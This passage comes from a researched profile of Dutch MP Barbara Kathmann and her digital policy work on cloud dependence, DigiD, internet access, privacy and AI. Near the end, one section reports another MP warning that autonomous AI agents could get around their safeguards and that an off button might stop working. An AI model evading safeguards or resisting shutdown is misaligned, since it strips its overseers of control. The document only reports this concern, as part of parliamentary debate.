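The VAT motion responded to the tax authority's plan to have an American company manage and maintain the system that collects about €1.5 billion in VAT each week. Kathmann said sources at the tax authority had told her it was still possible to stop the plan. Van den Berg asked why European alternatives had not won the contract if they were so good, and Kathmann admitted she had not been able to look into that.

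Aerdts wanted MPs to wait for a letter from the state secretary for finance and a debate on 19 March. Kathmann at first refused to withdraw the motion, but later held it over. Even without a vote, she got a promise from Aerdts to advise the state secretary against any irreversible steps until he had spoken to the House.

#### Adopted motions without money

Kathmann reminded the government that the House had already approved motions for new undersea data cables. She asked whether it would develop the public funding options that officials had worked out after one of her own motions. Aerdts agreed that the Netherlands needed the cables, but saw no point in developing the options further without a budget. The partners in the Arctic cable to Asia had about a year to produce a final, funded plan or risk losing a European subsidy.

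Kathmann also asked whether the government would help bring one of Europe's planned AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres, to the Netherlands. Aerdts supported the idea but said a Dutch bid would stand a good chance only if the government committed in advance to buying a substantial amount of computing power, and it had reserved no money for that.

In 2024, Kathmann submitted a motion on affordable internet for households in poverty. Aerdts agreed that internet access was a basic need but rejected a national scheme, because Dutch prices were not high by international standards. She preferred local help and gave Rotterdam as a good example.

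### The digital service and her next step

The central digital service is the idea of Kathmann's most likely to have shaped government policy. The House supported it in autumn 2025, and the new coalition then included such a service in its agreement. She may have influenced the agreement, but this sequence does not prove it, since other parties also wanted the service and helped write the cross-party paper.

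The coalition's version also has a limited task. Aerdts described it as a small, expert body that would set quality standards and safeguard design choices. As of March 2026, the government had not decided whether any existing public IT organisations would become part of it.

On 1 July Kathmann, by then an MP for PRO, asked for a letter soon after the summer recess setting out the government's ambitions and a timeline for the service. In the request, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Commissie-regeling van werkzaamheden commissie Digitale Zaken* (2026), she also asked how the government would use the House's earlier motions and proposals. She wanted a technical briefing, a round table and a full committee debate to follow.

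In the March debate she had also reminded the government that the House wanted a ban on addictive algorithms, at European level if possible and otherwise in Dutch law. Her planned bill on this subject goes further than her motions because companies would have to comply with it if it became law.

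## How she explains her interest in digital policy and AI

There is no readily available interview, podcast or profile in which Kathmann explains how she came to digital policy. Her first-person profile for the Dutch House of Representatives gives only a broader motive: "My mission is to take a stand against inequality." She mentions technology companies there once, saying that tech giants should no longer get away with tax evasion. She does not link her charity work or her years as alderwoman to digital policy in the profile.

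Kathmann has explained much more often why the subject matters. Most of these explanations come from debates between 2024 and 2026, for which the House publishes lightly edited transcripts. The transcripts are good evidence of the reasons she gives in public and how consistently she gives them, but weaker evidence of what drives her personally, because she was speaking for her party and often wanted support for a proposal. She also gave these reasons after she had taken on the subject, so they cannot show what first drew her to it.

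### Problems that nobody sees

In April 2024 Kathmann argued that digital problems get too little political attention because they are out of sight. In the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een notaoverleg* (2024), she gives an example that she said she always uses. People in Groningen, many of them elderly, had queued after a freezing night for an earthquake victims' subsidy that was far too small. MPs were outraged because they could see the queue. She said the same queues form online every day, but MPs do not stand up for the people in them because nobody sees them.

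She said that 2.5 million people in the Netherlands cannot take part digitally. In March 2026 she used the same figure for people who have persistent trouble arranging things online, which is a weaker claim.

Her most personal explanations are stories about people she has met. In 2024 she described a project in which she had to read an official letter as an illiterate man would see it, and could not get through it. In March 2026 she recalled spending a few days at a Rotterdam information point where people get help with digital government services. A 67-year-old man with a heart condition, who was sometimes homeless, had been unable to apply for his state pension online. A staff member helped him on the spot, and Kathmann said she was convinced this had saved his life. The story helps explain why she has fought for years to keep these information points, though it does not show how well they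 work in general.

### Digitalisation as a question of power

On 2 March 2026 Kathmann gave the committee her most general reason for the work. According to the Tweede Kamer, she said that digitalisation is never an end in itself but a means of sharing power in society more fairly. She also said it could drive sustainable innovation and make the economy strong and independent, so that it works for people and not for big money. Her link between digitalisation and sustainability goes back to her time as alderwoman.

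Her idea of power connects three subjects that otherwise have little in common: American suppliers, privacy and the price of an internet connection.

#### American suppliers

Kathmann made her argument about suppliers most sharply on 29 January 2026, in an exchange with Van den Berg of JA21 recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2026). She said countries have long used trade to apply pressure, and gave the example of President Bush threatening to stop doing business with European countries that would not support the invasion of Iraq. Digital services are now part of that trade, she argued, and if two thirds of the country depends on American technology companies, she concluded in English, "Trump has us by the balls". She also pointed out that, as chair of the meeting, she could switch Van den Berg's microphone on and off. She said that was normal in a debate, but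 she hoped he would do everything he could to stop anyone having such control over other parts of his life.

Van den Berg rejected Kathmann's charge that his party was taking the matter lightly. He said other parties' choices had made the Netherlands dependent on foreign countries, first for Russian and then for American gas, and that focusing on DigiD alone would lead to the same kind of panic. He wanted a general framework for such takeovers. Kathmann answered that nobody in the room had asked for a solution for DigiD alone.

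Earlier in the debate, he had also questioned the risk itself. He said the available information suggested that American law could target particular people or organisations, but that Trump could not simply press a "kill switch" for DigiD. He added that a large foreign company might protect data better than the Dutch government does. Zwinkels of the CDA considered the risk real and pointed to what had happened to email at the International Criminal Court. Van den Berg replied that the court's case involved an individual sanction and was not comparable.

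Kathmann's argument does not depend on an American shutdown being likely, because the ability to threaten one already gives a government leverage. But Van den Berg's point about security matters when choosing a replacement, because a Dutch supplier with weaker protection would lower the risk of a shutdown while raising the risk of a security breach.

For Kathmann, independence also means having a strong technology industry and being able to repair the government's own computers. When she asked state secretary Van Marum for the government's definition, he named freedom to choose and replace technology, enough expertise within the government, and deliberate limits on risky dependencies. The two definitions overlap a good deal, but Kathmann and Van Marum differed more on speed. She wanted to move the most sensitive communication and storage to Dutch and European companies soon, while he warned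 that alternatives were not always available.

She has the same concern about parliament's own power. In June 2025, according to the Tweede Kamer, Kathmann complained that the government could not and would not tell her how much it spent on large American technology companies, making it impossible to check very large sums. She also cited Court of Audit figures on the government's reliance on outside IT staff, including 48% at Logius, the agency responsible for DigiD.

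She uses blunter language in the media. After the 2025 election, the columnist Van Duijn quoted her in *Wie bewaakt onze DigiD* as telling a Radio 1 programme that tech billionaires "screw" people every day.

#### Privacy

In her March 2026 speech, Kathmann described privacy as protection against both companies and the state. She said the largest companies get rich by taking, combining and reselling personal data. In her view, public bodies sometimes keep too much data because old systems make it hard to delete anything, but too often they keep it because it is useful for profiling or surveillance. She called good data protection the best form of cybersecurity.

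This is also why she opposes the European proposal meant to combat child sexual abuse material, which critics call "chat control". She said it would lead to everyone's messages being scanned. Here her defence of privacy can conflict with her aim of keeping children safe online.

#### The price of a connection

In December 2025 Kathmann called digitalisation a great opportunity but also the great "unequaliser" of the twenty-first century, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Digitale inclusie*. Devices and subscriptions are expensive, and people without them have trouble accessing the government services they are entitled to. She wanted the House to declare the internet a basic need and the government to work out what followed from that.

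Van Marum advised against it. He agreed that people need the internet for important services, but said they could also use it in places such as libraries. He made the same points about low prices and local help as Aerdts did three months later. He also objected that Kathmann wanted to make the internet a public utility, and she replied that she had deliberately left that term out. He did not change his advice, which he said came from the minister.

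Her motion asked for less than he suggested, but his reading was understandable. In April 2024 she had said that the internet was a utility and that everyone had a right to a connection. Queeny Rajkowski of the VVD asked who would pay to connect the 19,000 households without a fixed connection. Kathmann put the cost at €120 million, or about €6,300 per household. She said telecoms companies should share the responsibility because they earn so much from people being online all day. When Rajkowski asked whether she wanted to make them pay, Kathmann said yes, although her first proposal would only ask the government to draw up a plan with them.

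### A committee that works together

In June 2025 Kathmann called the committee the finest in the House and said it showed that constructive politics works, because coalition and opposition put digital subjects on the agenda together. In March 2026 she estimated, without giving a basis, that its members agreed on about 80% of subjects.

Van Marum, who was about to leave office and had no need to flatter the opposition, also called the cooperation constructive. But parties agree more easily on aims than on money, and eight days after her March speech the House rejected her request for a funding proposal. Kathmann acknowledges that the subject is political, and likes to say that there is such a thing as a left-wing cloud and right-wing wifi.

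### What she says about AI

AI has become a more visible part of Kathmann's public profile. An earlier PublicSpaces biography gives her portfolio as "Digital Affairs and Privacy", and the 2026 one adds "responsible AI". Both are in the third person, and neither explains what she means by the term. Her speeches are more useful, and in them she usually treats AI as part of the same questions about power.

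#### Algorithms and generative AI in government

In April 2024 Kathmann said that algorithms had become the backbone of government systems and that nobody could see how they worked. She said this meant "a black box" was steering major government decisions about people's lives. She referred to the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. She proposed that when an algorithm helps select someone for a benefit fraud check, the letter they receive should state which characteristics led to the selection and how to object.

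Two months earlier, her party had been cautious about generative AI, which produces text, images and sound. In written questions published by the Tweede Kamer (2024), the GroenLinks-PvdA members accepted that it could play an important role in society if used well. But because they considered the risks so great, they remained critical of introducing a technology with too little regulation. Kathmann was the party's spokesperson, so she probably shared this view, but the document gives the group's position. She signed it as the committee's acting chair.

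The government's position on generative AI was on the agenda on 29 January 2026. Erkens of the VVD wanted the government to see AI more as an opportunity, and Vermeer of the farmers' party BBB said a human must remain responsible for decisions that affect citizens. Kathmann devoted her opening speech to DigiD, cloud services and the information points, and did not mention AI. Each speaker had four minutes, so her choice of topics shows what she considered most urgent that day, not a lack of interest in AI.

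In March, she objected to the Omnibus, a package of European proposals to simplify digital laws, because it included plans to weaken privacy law and AI regulation. The amendment to the EU's AI Act took effect in July 2026 and postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

#### Jobs

In a short debate on 8 April 2026 about the EU's strategy for wider use of AI, Kathmann said AI's impact on the labour market was already gigantic and would grow. The Tweede Kamer's *Mededeling Apply AI-strategie* quotes her as saying that something is going badly wrong if many people's first encounter with AI is losing their job.

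*Motie van de leden Kathmann en Patijn* (Kathmann and Patijn, 2026) says that the use of AI must not come at the expense of job security and that workers must always have a say in it. It asks the government to draw up plans for each sector with employers and workers. Kathmann had already named technological change as one cause of insecurity at work in her council CV around 2018.

#### Products designed to hold attention

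In October 2026 Kathmann discussed AI and social media in a podcast by the Dutch broadcaster PowNed. According to PowNed's *Nederland hangt aan het Big Tech-infuus*, she warned that companies are making digital products seem more and more human, and that they can deliberately design platforms to keep people scrolling, buying and coming back. She wanted politicians to intervene much more firmly in such design choices. On who should be in charge, PowNed quotes her directly as saying, "That online world is ours." The rest is the broadcaster's summary, which does not make clear whether the human-like products she meant were chatbots, AI companions or something else.

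Kathmann had criticised addictive design before, but in April 2024 she blamed China, which she said was deliberately making Dutch children "dumber" through TikTok while protecting its own. Valize of the PVV did not believe this and asked whether it would be better to inform people about the risks than to ban apps, since bans could hold back innovation. Kathmann agreed that information was always the most important thing, but thought a ban might be necessary where an app threatened national security. By 2026 her explanation was mainly commercial. She said companies keep people on their phones to collect more data, and this reasoning was behind the bill on addictive algorithms that she was preparing that autumn.

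She was due to speak at a party event in 's-Hertogenbosch on 18 September 2026 about how data and AI could contribute to a sustainable and fair society. Dutch IT Channel's *Tweede Kamerlid Barbara Kathmann spreekt in Den Bosch* (2026) lists responsible AI and sustainable digitalisation among her priorities, but it is an announcement published ten days before the event, so it doesn't show what she said there.

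#### Loss of control over advanced AI

Other MPs have spoken about the danger that people could lose control of AI systems. In the April 2024 debate, Jesse Six Dijkstra warned of autonomous agents that could get around their safeguards, and asked what anyone could do if "the big red off button" stopped working. Kathmann spoke later in the same round and did not take up the point. There is no readily available statement in which she discusses this danger, but she may well have done so in one of her many other debates or interviews.

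Kathmann said in the PowNed podcast that "we have completely lost our grip". According to the broadcaster, she was talking about Microsoft, DigiD and internet cables, and so about dependence on companies.

Kathmann has asked for better warning of AI's risks in general. In September 2025, she and Six Dijkstra proposed an AI council in *Motie van de leden Kathmann en Six Dijkstra*, arguing that the government had a blind spot on AI and that independent experts could point out opportunities and risks sooner. In *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie*, Laurens Dassen of Volt similarly criticises parliament, describing an alarming lack of urgency among MPs and arguing that AI is developing far faster than democratic control. The AI council could advise on loss of control, but the motion does not mention that risk.
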